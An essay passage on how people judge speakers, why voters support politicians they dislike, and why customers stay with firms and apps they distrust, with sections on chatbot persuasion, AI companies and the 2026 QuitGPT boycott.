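Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When later experiments used statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", participants no longer accepted them automatically.

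They also accept that liars show few signs of lying in their faces or voices, and note that even three-year-olds can lie undetected. They think lie-detection experiments test the wrong skill, because the judges typically watch a stranger they know almost nothing about. In ordinary life, people can ask whether the story fits what they know, who gains if they believe it, and what the speaker would lose if it proved false.

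Levine's own research partly supports this. In a 2002 study he helped conduct, students recalled lies they had uncovered, and most had learnt the truth from other people, physical evidence or a confession. But they often learnt it long afterwards, which would be too late for someone who had already handed over money. Mercier himself once gave twenty euros to a stranger who falsely claimed to be a doctor without his wallet.

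Sperber and colleagues also object to the theory that people trust by default, because people can't notice a reason for suspicion unless they are already somewhat alert to it. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide only because everyone is half-consciously watching where the others are going.

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian argued from the evidence on lie detection that communication is reliable mainly because speakers are honest, and that vigilant listeners contribute little. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, replied that speakers are honest largely because listeners are vigilant, since people lie less when they may be caught. If he is right, trusting by default is safest among people who will meet again and can damage one another's reputations, and riskier with a stranger who will soon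 be gone.

One theory is that vigilance always runs at a low level, and another is that it starts only when something triggers it. Both imply that people will usually believe a plausible speaker who gives them no cause for doubt.

### Artificial speakers

A chatbot may be that kind of speaker if Maynard is right that its fluency and attentiveness get past checks that evolved for human speakers. But Mercier said in the 80,000 Hours interview that he did not think people should worry about AI making public debate worse, though he added that he knew little about language models. *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), which he wrote with Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, had already called fears about generative AI and misinformation overblown.

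Much of his case is that attention is hard to get. Commissioning an opinion article costs a few thousand dollars, but getting many people to read it costs far more, so making the writing cheaper changes little. Honest journalists can also use AI to make their work more engaging. Skilled forgers could doctor photographs long before AI, yet people still believe a picture in a newspaper they trust because the newspaper's reputation is at stake. If people lost faith in every source, he expects they would stop changing their minds rather than believe whatever they saw.

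These are good reasons to doubt that a flood of AI-written articles would transform public opinion. They apply less well to a chatbot that people choose to consult, since it already has their attention. Mercier also said that a proper discussion changes minds when the listener has no reason to distrust the speaker and the speaker can answer objections. He expected a brilliant philosopher to persuade far more readers by talking to each of them than through books. He thought AI could add most through this kind of personalised argument, but he found it hard to see how anyone could do it at scale, because people have so little time.

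Chatbots have removed one obstacle, since a single system can hold millions of such discussions at once. The attitude changes Hackenburg and colleagues measured are compatible with open vigilance, because under that theory people should respond to arguments. The changes are harder to reconcile with Mercier's confidence about AI, although the researchers paid participants to spend time that he says people lack.

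This openness protects people only if they can tell good arguments from ones that just seem good. Anyone can check the answer to the bat-and-ball problem in a few seconds, but almost nobody can check a chatbot's account of twenty studies on immigration and wages during a conversation, so the listener has to judge the source instead. Mercier expects competition and reputation to keep sources honest, as when rival newspapers expose one another's errors. That works less well when the claims are made in millions of private conversations that no rival can read.

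Open vigilance also checks only messages, so it offers little protection against things that people enjoy. Wiblin suggested to Mercier that slot-machine designers were exploiting a bug in the human brain. Mercier agreed that this was manipulation, but said his theory didn't cover the mechanisms involved, because nobody has to talk a gambler into visiting a casino. A companion chatbot could keep its users in the same way, without having to convince them of anything false.

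## Why voters support politicians they find unpleasant

Mercier's theory is about how people decide whether to believe a politician. It explains less about why people vote for a politician they already consider a crook. Voters can do this without being deceived about him, as many did in Louisiana in 1991. Edwin Edwards, a Democratic former governor who had been tried twice for corruption without being convicted, faced David Duke, a Republican who had led a Ku Klux Klan group. Bumper stickers read "Vote for the Crook", and Edwards won with about 61% of the vote. In France in 2002, left-wing voters reluctantly helped Jacques Chirac, who had faced corruption allegations for years, win 82% of the vote against the far-right Jean-Marie Le Pen.

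According to the view that people choose knowingly, elections with an unpleasant candidate differ from ordinary ones only in degree. Supporters of an unpleasant politician usually know his faults but think the alternative is worse. Voters choose from a short list and can't combine one candidate's policies with another's manners. A voter can therefore tell a pollster that a candidate is dishonest and vote for him the next day without contradicting herself.

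Hostility to the other party gives voters a strong reason to support a politician they find unpleasant. In a Pew Research Center poll from the summer of 2016, 53% of Donald Trump's supporters said their choice was mainly a vote against Hillary Clinton, and 46% of hers said they were mainly voting against him. In 2020, 56% of Joe Biden's supporters told Pew that their main reason for supporting him was that he was not Trump. The political scientists Alan Abramowitz and Steven Webster (2016) call this negative partisanship. They found that since the 1980s Americans had come to dislike the opposing party much more and to vote more loyally for their own, even though they liked their own party no more than before.

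People's accounts of their own motives are weak evidence, though. Someone embarrassed to have voted for a candidate may prefer to say he was voting against the opponent.

### How a voter might weigh policy against character

The political scientists Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, express the trade-off as a formula. Each voter has a favourite position on an issue and loses something when a candidate's position is far from it. The loss is the square of the distance, so a large gap hurts much more than a small one. The voter then subtracts a penalty if the candidate has done something that voters of all parties dislike. With a single issue, given a weight of 1, the formula is:

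value of a candidate = −(voter's position − candidate's position)² − penalty

Graham and Svolik apply the penalty to breaches of democratic rules, but it can apply equally well to bad character. Suppose a voter called Ruth is at 7 on a scale where 0 means high taxes and generous public services, and 10 means low taxes and few services. The low-tax candidate bullies his staff and lies about it. His high-tax rival is a decent woman Ruth would happily have as a neighbour. The table shows how large the penalty must be before Ruth switches to the rival.

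| Bully's position | Rival's position | Ruth's policy loss with the bully | Ruth's policy loss with the rival | Penalty that makes her switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 9 | More than 8 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 16 | More than 16 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 25 | More than 24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 | 36 | More than 32 |

If Ruth dislikes bullying enough to set the penalty at 12, she rejects the bully when the candidates are two points apart but votes for him at every wider gap. She thinks equally badly of him in every row. In the last two rows he has even moved away from her views, but the rival's move is worse for her.

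When the candidates are equally far from the centre, as they are here, the penalty needed to make a voter desert the bully is twice the gap between the candidates multiplied by the voter's distance from the centre. If everyone sets the penalty at 12, the bully loses his natural supporters between 5 and 8 when the gap is two points, but only those between 5 and 5.75 when it is eight. If the parties move apart, an electorate can therefore become more forgiving without anyone's moral views changing.

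### Whether voters punish their own side

Graham and Svolik tested the idea in 2018 by asking 1,691 American voters to choose between pairs of invented candidates for a state legislature. The researchers assigned each candidate's party, policies and personal details at random. They also gave some candidates an undemocratic position, such as support for closing polling stations in areas that favoured the other party. In an earlier survey, the vast majority of these voters had recognised such practices as undemocratic, so ignorance can explain little of how they chose.

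Taking an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's share of the vote from 50% to 38.3%. But random assignment produced some odd candidates, such as Republicans well to the left of their Democratic opponents. In contests between a Democrat and a Republican whose policies differed in the usual direction, the loss was 3.5 points instead of 11.7, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

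The results fit the formula. The offender lost 12.9 points when respondents saw little difference between the two candidates' policies, but only 3 when they strongly preferred one candidate's policies. Party also mattered. When both candidates behaved well, 63.1% of respondents chose their own party's candidate, and 54.8% still did when that candidate was the offender, so only about 13% of the loyal voters switched. Democrats and Republicans were about equally lenient.

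Respondents punished candidates more severely for extramarital affairs, or for a conviction for underpaying taxes, than for undemocratic positions. This is some evidence that voters do mind a politician's private failings.

A real election gave a similar result. In 2017, the day before a special election for Montana's seat in the US House of Representatives, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a *Guardian* reporter who had repeatedly asked him about health care. The state's three major newspapers withdrew their endorsements the next morning. By then, officials had already received more than 90% of the postal ballots. Graham and Svolik could therefore compare how far the Republican vote had shifted since 2016 among people who voted before and after the assault.

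Gianforte won the seat by six points, although the assault cost him an estimated 3.6 percentage points among election-day voters in the 87 precincts studied. Voters in moderate precincts punished him most, while those in strongly Republican precincts barely did.

Virginia's Democratic voters faced a similar choice in 2025. A month before the election, the press published old text messages in which Jay Jones, the Democratic candidate for attorney general, had imagined shooting a Republican leader. Jones won with about 53% of the vote, a few points behind the Democrat who won the governorship that day. The gap suggests that some voters punished him, though the two candidates and their opponents also differed in other ways. In Britain, Andrew Eggers (2014) found that voters were more lenient towards politicians implicated in the 2009 parliamentary expenses scandal in constituencies where the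 local contest between the parties mattered more.

One of Graham and Svolik's results fits poorly with the idea that people are choosing a lesser evil. If voters tolerate misconduct mainly to keep the other party out, they should punish it far more when both candidates belong to the same party. Candidates who behaved undemocratically lost 13.3 points in those contests and 10.4 points when their opponent came from a different party, a difference barely distinguishable from zero. Candidates from the same party still differed on policy, which may explain some of the leniency. Graham and Svolik deliberately chose modest violations, many of which a politician could present as legal. Many respondents may have recognised the conduct as undemocratic and not cared very much.

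### What happens when voters learn of wrongdoing

Exposing a corrupt politician should lose him votes if his supporters back him because he has deceived them, but it should change little if they already know what he is like. *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti, 2020) pooled the experiments that had told people about politicians' corruption. The information reduced corrupt candidates' vote share by about 32 percentage points in survey experiments, but on average it had no effect in field experiments before real elections.

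Incerti suggests that some of the gap between the surveys and the field experiments comes from how the studies work, rather than from voters condemning corruption in principle and accepting it in practice. Survey respondents give up nothing by rejecting an imaginary corrupt politician, and doing so makes them look principled. In the field experiments, voters may throw away a leaflet about a real one without reading it. The surveys therefore probably exaggerate how much voters punish corruption, and the field experiments may understate it.

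In experiments in the Brazilian state of Pernambuco, the political scientist Taylor Boas and colleagues (2019) found that voters said they would punish a hypothetical mayor whose accounts auditors had rejected. But when the researchers told voters that auditors had rejected their own mayor's accounts, the news had no detectable effect on how they voted.

EGAP (Evidence in Governance and Politics), a research network, coordinated seven randomised trials in six countries and found no overall evidence that typical voter information campaigns work. One trial, in Mexico, may help explain why. EGAP's *The Effect of Incumbent Malfeasance Revelations* reports that telling voters about the governing party's misuse of public money did not change their beliefs on average, because they had already assumed roughly the right amount of wrongdoing. The party's share of the vote rose by 3 points. This does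 not show that voters were content with their choice, since someone who thinks every party steals sees no honest party to vote for.

Other evidence shows that exposing corruption can hurt politicians in elections. Brazil's federal government used a lottery to choose which towns' spending to audit. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2008) compared mayors whose audits came out before an election with those whose audits came out afterwards. Publishing evidence of corruption reduced mayors' chances of re-election, especially where a local radio station could report it. So some corrupt politicians do survive because voters haven't heard about the corruption, even in Brazil, where people have a stock phrase for a politician who "steals but gets things done". News seems most likely to change votes when it is credible, widely shared and worse than people expected.

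These studies rarely show whether individual supporters believed the bad news. Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017) measured belief and support separately in *Processing political misinformation*. In November 2015, when Trump was one of 14 candidates for the Republican nomination, they showed Americans four false and four true statements he had made while campaigning. The participants rated how much they believed each statement, read a short explanation of whether it was true, and rated their belief again, either immediately or a week later.

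Trump's supporters believed statements more when researchers attributed them to him, whether the statements were true or false. After the researchers corrected the false statements, supporters' belief in them fell substantially, although some of it returned within a week. Their stated likelihood of voting for him barely changed, and those who changed their beliefs most were no more likely than the others to change their vote.

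The experiment's design made Trump look better than a fact-checker normally would, because every participant learnt that half of his statements were true. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that supporters do not require a politician to be truthful. Michael Aird and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 370 Australians and politicians from both sides, and varied the proportion of true and false statements to address this problem. When participants saw more corrections than confirmations, their support for the politicians fell. Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2020) made a similar change in the United States, using statements by Trump and by the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Participants then felt only slightly less warmly towards both men.

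*Would I lie to you?*, a study of misinformation and party loyalty around Brexit, reviews earlier research which found that people often keep relying on a false claim in their reasoning even after a correction leads them to rate it as less believable. Some supporters who seem to know the truth may therefore still be partly influenced by the lie.

### Whether unpleasantness is part of the attraction

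In the explanations so far, voters put up with bad character in return for something else. Some researchers think bad character can itself attract voters. The sociologists Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2018), in *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue*, set out to explain why supporters might find a politician authentic when they know he is lying.

Hahl and colleagues' explanation depends on the kind of lie. When Bill Clinton denied having had sexual relations with Monica Lewinsky, he lied about something few others could know and hoped people would believe him. They contrast this with a "common-knowledge lie", where the audience can see that the claim is false and knows that the speaker can see it too. A politician who tells such a lie openly breaks the rule that politicians should tell the truth. To people who think the establishment uses its rules to keep them down, breaking those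 rules can look brave. It also makes the politician unacceptable to the establishment, so his supporters have less reason to fear that he will join it.

Hahl and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 824 Americans, using an invented student election about banning alcohol on campus. A sham personality test placed each participant in the same group as one of the candidates. In some versions, the candidate who opposed the ban falsely claimed that the research behind it had not passed peer review, although participants already knew it had. He also accused the researchers of having a "radical feminist agenda". In other versions, he made the same criticism truthfully and left out the insult.

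The researchers also varied whether the people in charge seemed fair. In the first experiment, some participants read that the student president used his position for his own benefit and ignored a student who needed help. Others read that he had gone out of his way to help. Members of the challenger's group then rated how authentic the challenger was on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Challenger who lied | Challenger who told the truth |
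|---|---|---|
| President seemed self-serving | 5.61 | 3.68 |
| President seemed fair | 3.46 | 4.46 |

Lying made the challenger seem more authentic only to his own group, and only when its members had a grievance. When they had none, lying hurt him even with them. The second experiment, in which an established group felt that the college was favouring newcomers, showed the same pattern, but the benefit from lying was smaller (5.22 against 4.71). Trump and Clinton voters reacted broadly alike, although each subgroup was small.

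These ratings are only indirect evidence of how people vote. Participants judged the candidate's authenticity and guessed how strongly other people would support him, but did not choose between candidates themselves. The liar also insulted women, so the experiments cannot separate the appeal of the lie from the appeal of the insult.

A survey that Hahl and colleagues ran after the 2016 election suggests the theory is relevant to real politicians. Most Trump supporters did not believe his claim that the Chinese had invented the concept of climate change, yet they considered him highly authentic. They rated him lower on sincerity and consideration. MIT Sloan quoted Zuckerman Sivan as saying that such listeners pick up an "underlying message that the establishment is illegitimate".

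If so, these supporters are not fooled by the lie, but they may still be open to manipulation. Their admiration depends on a grievance, and the researchers created one with a few paragraphs about a fictional college. It would be harder to create a grievance against institutions people know well, though a persuader could often build on one they already had.

Another reason voters might want an unpleasant leader is that they expect conflict with another group. In *Perceived Conflict and Leader Dominance* (2017), the Danish political scientists Lasse Laustsen and Michael Bang Petersen argue that people prefer dominant leaders in this situation. An aggressive leader may be unpleasant, but he may also be useful in a fight if he is on your side. A 25-country study by Laustsen and colleagues (2025) also found that conflict between groups increased the preference for dominant leaders. This could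 help explain why politicians who pick fights also tell voters that they are surrounded by enemies. But a leader can be dominant and still be honest and polite.

Alessandro Nai, a political scientist in Amsterdam, studies politicians' "dark" traits: narcissism, psychopathy (meaning callousness) and Machiavellianism (a readiness to deceive and exploit others). In an experiment he and colleagues published in 2021, American participants generally liked invented candidates less if the candidates had dark traits, but participants who had such traits themselves were less put off. This suggests that most voters see such a character as a drawback in a leader, while a minority find it appealing.

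Nai and colleagues also reported, in *Ripping the public apart?* (2025), that voters were more hostile to the other side when their own side's leader had a darker personality. The leader may have stirred up the hostility, or hostile voters may have picked the leader. The study relied on scholars' ratings of politicians' personalities, which the scholars' own political preferences may have influenced.

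The psychologists Jeremy Frimer and Linda Skitka found in *The Montagu Principle* (2018) that incivility lowered politicians' approval even among their own supporters. This is the strongest evidence against the common belief among commentators that insults please a politician's base even if they offend everyone else. The principle is named after Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, an 18th-century writer who remarked that civility costs nothing and buys everything.

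Frimer and colleagues (2023) found that members of the US Congress became more uncivil on Twitter between 2009 and 2019, and that their uncivil posts attracted more likes and shares. The people who like and share these posts are a small, unusually keen part of a politician's following. Uncivil posts can delight them while mildly disappointing most of the politician's voters, but the disappointed voters will still vote for him if they think the other party is bad enough.

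Overall, this research fits the lesser-evil view better than the idea that voters generally enjoy bad behaviour. Aggrieved groups, voters who expect conflict and people with dark traits seem to be partial exceptions. Supporters who tolerate a politician's character might switch to a more agreeable candidate with the same policies, but those who admire it would have little reason to.

### Standards that change to fit the leader

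Ruth chooses knowingly only if her view of how bad bullying is doesn't depend on who the bully is. Polls of white evangelicals suggest that many people judge bad behaviour differently depending on who is responsible. In 2011 the Public Religion Research Institute asked Americans whether an elected official who commits an immoral act in private life can still behave ethically in public life. Among white evangelical Protestants, 30% said yes. In October 2016, with Trump as the Republican candidate, 72% did. Among all Americans the share rose from 44% to 61%, while among people with no religion it hardly changed.

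Evangelical leaders once firmly opposed overlooking politicians' misconduct. During the Clinton scandal in 1998, the Southern Baptist Convention warned in a resolution that tolerating serious wrongdoing by leaders "sears the conscience of the culture". Most Democrats were then willing to separate Clinton's conduct from his performance as president.

PRRI's figures also have an innocent explanation. The question did not mention Trump, and the two polls surveyed different people. Some evangelicals may have first thought seriously about private morality when they faced a difficult choice, and concluded that they had been too strict. If their principles had really changed, they would have become just as forgiving of Democrats, but PRRI's question could not show whether they had.

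In an experiment, Graham and Svolik estimated that voters penalised undemocratic conduct about 48% less when the offender belonged to their own party. If Ruth's penalty for bullying shrank by the same proportion, it would fall from 12 to about 6, and she would vote for the bully even when the candidates were only two points apart. She would sincerely say that she had considered his character and decided that policy mattered more. But her party loyalty would already have decided her vote, because she would have deserted a candidate of the other party for the same behaviour.

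This differs from a free choice, in which a voter knowingly accepts a leader's bad character in exchange for a policy and will leave if the character gets worse or the policy is withdrawn. The difference matters for manipulation because a voter whose standards adjust to the leader may never reach the point of leaving, since each new offence can lower her standards again. She might even adopt the leader's policies as her own, and then a change of policy would no longer give her a reason to leave. The studies so far mostly observe voters at only one point in time, so they cannot show how often this happens.

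Voters who judge their own candidate accurately can still misjudge the alternative. Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood (2018) found that Americans were greatly mistaken about who supports each party. On average, they thought that 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when the true figure was about 2%, and that 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, when about 6% were.

Errors of this kind can decide a vote. Suppose the bully stands at 7, where Ruth does, and his rival stands at 3. Ruth will switch to the rival only if her penalty for the bully is above 16. If a persuader convinces her that the rival stands at 1, the penalty must be above 36. The persuader can do this without telling her anything about the bully or making her despise him less.

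In *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* (2023), Alia Braley and colleagues found that American partisans were willing to break democratic rules to the extent that they believed their opponents would. In two experiments with more than 4,000 people in total, the researchers told partisans that the other side was more committed to those rules than they had assumed. The participants then became more committed to the rules themselves, and less willing to vote for candidates who broke them. Swire and colleagues had barely changed anyone's vote by correcting beliefs about a favoured politician, so correcting beliefs about his opponents may work better. A persuader could also keep supporters loyal by making them think worse of the other side.

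## Why people stay with companies they dislike

Voters have to choose from a short list on a fixed day, but customers can usually leave a company whenever they like. This makes it harder to explain why so many people keep giving money or time to firms they complain about.

A man who thinks his bank behaves disgracefully may stay because no other bank would give him such a cheap mortgage, or because moving his salary and direct debits would take a weekend. He may think the bank would never notice one lost account, so leaving would take effort and achieve nothing. Or he may identify with the bank, perhaps because he admires its founder, and feel that leaving would be disloyal.

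Each reason a customer might have for staying with a bank he dislikes predicts different behaviour. If he stays for the mortgage, he will stay even when someone offers to do all the paperwork, and he will still prefer his bank after trying another. If he stays to avoid the paperwork, he will leave once someone else does it. If he thinks leaving alone is pointless, he will leave when others do. If he identifies with the founder, a scandal should put him off less than it does other customers. A survey of satisfaction alone cannot separate these explanations, so researchers have to change the terms of leaving and see what people do.

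### Liking the product but not the maker

Some customers condemn a company and buy from it without feeling any contradiction. Amit Bhattacharjee, Jonathan Berman and Americus Reed (2013) studied how people keep supporting public figures who have behaved badly. Some people decide that the behaviour was not so bad. Others judge the person's performance separately from his morality, which the researchers named moral decoupling. A golf fan does this when he says that Tiger Woods treated his wife terribly but is still a magnificent golfer. In their experiments, people found decoupling easier to justify than making excuses, because they did not have to condone the behaviour. Decoupling was harder when the misconduct affected the performance itself, as when an athlete takes drugs to win.

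A shopper can similarly condemn how a retailer treats its warehouse staff while agreeing that her parcels arrive on time. If both judgements are correct, nobody has fooled her. By the same logic, decoupling should protect a company less when its misconduct makes its product worse, as when a bank overcharges its customers.

Other customers avoid learning things about a product that might upset them. Kristine Ehrich and Julie Irwin (2005) let people choose which facts to see about products such as wooden desks. Many did not ask whether the wood came from endangered rainforest, yet people took this into account when the researchers told them. Ehrich and Irwin called this wilful ignorance and thought people wanted to avoid upsetting answers, which would give those who care about rainforests the most reason not to ask.

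Wilful ignorance falls between being deceived and choosing knowingly. The shopper suspects that the answer might be bad, and the manufacturer does not have to lie to her as long as the label does not give it. Information may therefore change more minds among shoppers than it did among the Mexican voters, who had already assumed roughly the right amount of corruption. But as in the surveys about corrupt politicians, participants give up nothing by saying no, so the effect on real purchases is probably smaller.

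### Habit, defaults and untried rivals

Google has about 90% of the world's web search market, and in 2024 a US court ruled that it was a monopolist that had behaved anticompetitively. Google replies that people use it because it is better, and that they can easily switch to a competitor. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a field experiment with American desktop users. A browser extension recorded which search engine participants used, and 1,461 of them kept it installed for the full two months.

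The researchers asked some Google users which search engine they wanted as their default, then showed them step by step how to set it. Only 1.2% chose Microsoft's Bing, even though switching took little effort, which seems to support Google.

Other Google users were offered money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks. They then chose between the two again, without payment. Of those who had switched for $10, 33% kept Bing. In a later survey of those who kept it, 66% said it was better than they had expected. Many people had apparently preferred Google without knowing much about Bing.

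The researchers offered another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and gave them no instructions afterwards. Of those who accepted, 46% were still using Bing two months later. When the researchers asked people in this group why they had kept it, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy. If those answers are typical, about a fifth of everyone who accepted the offer stayed with Bing through inertia alone, just as some Google users stay with Google.

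Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate that Bing's market share would rise from 11% to 24% if everyone paid attention, knew how good both search engines were and could switch without effort. Most people would still choose Google, so preference explains most of its market position, though many of those preferences are weak. An offer of $1 was enough to raise Bing's share among Google users to 31% for the two weeks.

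The participants were people who take online surveys for money, so small payments may sway them more than most people. Search engines are also among the easiest products to leave. A customer who changes banks has to move her payments, and someone who leaves a social network may lose touch with friends.

### Products whose users wish they did not exist

People can use a product every day without being better off because it exists, although economists normally infer that they are. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues show how this can happen in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024). They asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The main analysis covered 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

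The students had a reason to answer honestly. A computer would generate an offer, and a student selected to take part would be paid that amount if she had said she would accept less. Asking for more than she needed could therefore lose her a deal she wanted but could not raise the payment. On average, users wanted $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram.

The researchers then described a much larger study, in which everyone taking part at the student's university would leave the platform together. They asked whether she would want to be paid for this or would pay to make it happen. On average, TikTok users would pay $24 and Instagram users $6. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something to have the platform switched off for everyone, including themselves.

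To see how someone can want $55 to leave a platform and also pay to be rid of it, set the value of a world without the platform at zero. The average TikTok user would pay $24 to reach that world, so using TikTok alongside everyone else must be worth −$24 to her. She would also need $55 to become the only person without it, so that must be $55 worse again, or −$79. In the paper's terms:

gain from using = value of using it when others do − value of not using it when others do

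For TikTok this is −24 − (−79) = 55.

| Situation over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including her | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone uses it except her | −$79 | −$53 |

She cannot reach the top row by herself. If she leaves while the others stay, she only moves from the middle row to the bottom one. So she keeps using TikTok, which helps make leaving unattractive for everyone else. This can happen even if she isn't gullible, addicted or mistaken about anything. When the researchers asked users why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

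Students might have been expressing a dislike of technology companies, or of other people staring at their phones. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps, which do little harm to people who don't use them. Users placed a large positive value on the existence of these apps, so neither general hostility to technology nor the wording of the questions can easily explain the TikTok results.

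Fear of missing out cannot be the whole explanation, though. Users still wanted $39 to leave TikTok when the researchers asked them to suppose that all the other participating students had also received an offer to leave. Some of TikTok's appeal must therefore come from entertainment, habit or friends elsewhere. Combined with the −$24, this also suggests that many students would enjoy TikTok more if fewer people around them used it.

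The dollar figures may not apply to students in general, because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Those who refused may value the platforms more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused still said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57% of those who agreed.

Something similar may happen with status goods. In a survey from a 2023 draft paper by Bursztyn and colleagues, 44% of people who had bought themselves luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex said they would prefer a world without such brands. These answers were hypothetical, so they are weaker evidence than the choices about TikTok. But they fit the idea that people sometimes buy things mainly to avoid falling behind.

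Boycotts have a similar coordination problem. Each customer bears the full burden of leaving, but the effect on the company depends on whether thousands of others leave too.

### When customers leave, and when loyalty brings them in

In July 2020 the head of Goya, a large Latin food brand, praised Donald Trump. His critics called for a boycott, and his defenders urged people to buy more. Most social media posts and news coverage were about the boycott, but *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) found from purchase records that Goya's sales rose by 22%. The increase disappeared within three weeks.

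Goya's sales rose by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties, which suggests that political loyalty can raise sales briefly. According to SciTechDaily, first-time buyers in these areas did not keep buying the brand. In heavily Democratic counties, a modest boycott effect lasted up to eight weeks. Latino consumers, who are Goya's core customers and tend to lean Democratic, did not significantly reduce their purchases. The effort of switching can hardly explain this, because another brand is often on the same shelf. Purchase records cannot show whether these customers preferred Goya's food, had not heard about the speech, or thought that one tin would make no difference.

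Tesla seems to have suffered much more from its chief executive's politics. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) compared new car registrations in US counties with different shares of Democratic voters. Before Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in October 2022, Democratic areas were buying more Teslas than Republican ones, and the gap was widening. After that the trend reversed, and buyers in Democratic areas shifted towards other electric and hybrid cars by almost exactly as much as they shifted away from Tesla. The paper estimates that without Musk's politics, Tesla would have sold between 1 and 1.26 million more cars in the United States by April 2025, which is 67% to 83% more than it did.

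Industry analysts who spoke to Axios for *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) were sceptical of the study's estimate. It implies that without Musk's political activity, Tesla would have sold roughly a million cars a year in the United States, but the company sold about 671,000 there in 2023, its best year. Kenneth Gillingham replied that Tesla could have built that many cars.

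The method also attributes to Musk any shift from Tesla to its rivals in Democratic areas after October 2022, though new models from other manufacturers might have caused some of it. The working paper has not been peer reviewed. The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size, because the share of Democrats with a negative view of Musk rose from 28% in August 2021 to 92% in March 2025 in NBC polls cited by the paper.

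Admiring Tesla's founder evidently did not make many people want an electric car. Over the same period, the share of Republicans with a positive view of Musk rose from 30% to 75%, yet Gillingham and colleagues saw no increase in Tesla sales in strongly Republican counties beyond the slow growth already under way.

Admiration may do more to keep existing customers than to attract new ones. Sabine Einwiller and colleagues (2006) found that people who identified strongly with a company were less affected by moderately bad publicity about it. This difference disappeared when the publicity was extremely bad.

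The difference between Goya and Tesla may partly come down to how people buy cars. Someone buying a new car compares several models anyway, so inertia does little to keep her with one brand. Neighbours can also see a Tesla parked outside the house for years. But selling could cost existing owners thousands of dollars, so some kept the car and bought a bumper sticker reading "I bought this car before I knew Elon was crazy".

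### AI companies

Many people distrust AI companies, and many use their products. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew also found that the share who had ever used OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT rose from 18% in mid-2023 to 34% in early 2025. These could in principle be different people, because 59% and 34% add up to less than 100%, but use has kept growing. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly users in February 2025, and IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) put the number at 900 million a year later.

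A boycott in early 2026 tested how easily those users would leave. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, the organisers objected to political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the US immigration enforcement agency's use of an OpenAI model to screen job applicants. They claimed just over 17,000 pledges at that stage. The campaign grew sharply at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on a classified military network and its rival Anthropic said it would not go ahead with a similar arrangement.

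Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reported estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. On 28 February, the number of Americans uninstalling the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in a day. New downloads fell by 13% that day and by a further 5% the next. Downloads of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, rose by 37% on 27 February and 51% on 28 February. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Claude had passed ChatGPT in Apple's app rankings.

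These percentages are large partly because few people uninstall an app on an ordinary day. By 5 March the campaign claimed that more than 1.5 million people had pledged to delete ChatGPT. Even if all of them were users and kept their promise, they would make up only about one in 600 of its weekly users. People can also delete the app but keep using the website, or reinstall it a month later. The figures cover only a few days, and such an effect can fade quickly, as it did in the Goya case.

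Leaving ChatGPT is fairly easy, so the effort of switching probably does not explain why most people stayed. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 users of AI chat assistants, found that they routinely used two or three assistants for different tasks. Unlike TikTok users, most chatbot users also do not need their friends to be on the same service. The people who stayed may not have heard about the military contract, may have seen nothing wrong with it, or may have thought ChatGPT was worth using despite it.

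### Holding people without persuading them

Chatbots can become harder to leave as people build their work and routines around them. When OpenAI withdrew a model called GPT-4o, some users protested online. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 of their posts and found that about 13% described practical dependence, such as having built the model into their work, and about 27% expressed emotional attachment. People who post protests are probably more dependent than most, so these figures are a poor guide to ordinary users. They do show that people can depend on a particular model even when the company offers a newer one.

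A company that holds its customers through habit can treat them worse without losing many of them. In part of the web search experiment, Allcott and colleagues secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page, putting the least relevant first. People rated the search engine lower, but the researchers could not detect any effect on how many used it. Their best estimate was that Bing's share fell by 3.4 percentage points, though the true fall could have been anywhere from zero to 9 points. If users tolerate results that they can tell are worse, a slight bias that they cannot detect would give them even less reason to leave.

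A company can also gain by making life less pleasant for people who don't use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhones, which show messages from other iPhones in blue and from Android phones in green. The colour doesn't make the iPhone better, but it may lead a teenager to buy one to avoid being the odd one out. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), they argue that their findings strengthen the case for regulating such features.

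A company can do all this without changing anyone's opinion. Open vigilance gives little protection here, because a TikTok user can have no false beliefs and still be worse off for using the app. An AI company that wanted money or attention could therefore exploit people without being a strong persuader. It might not be able to change how they vote this way, because people who cannot easily leave a service may still distrust what it tells them.

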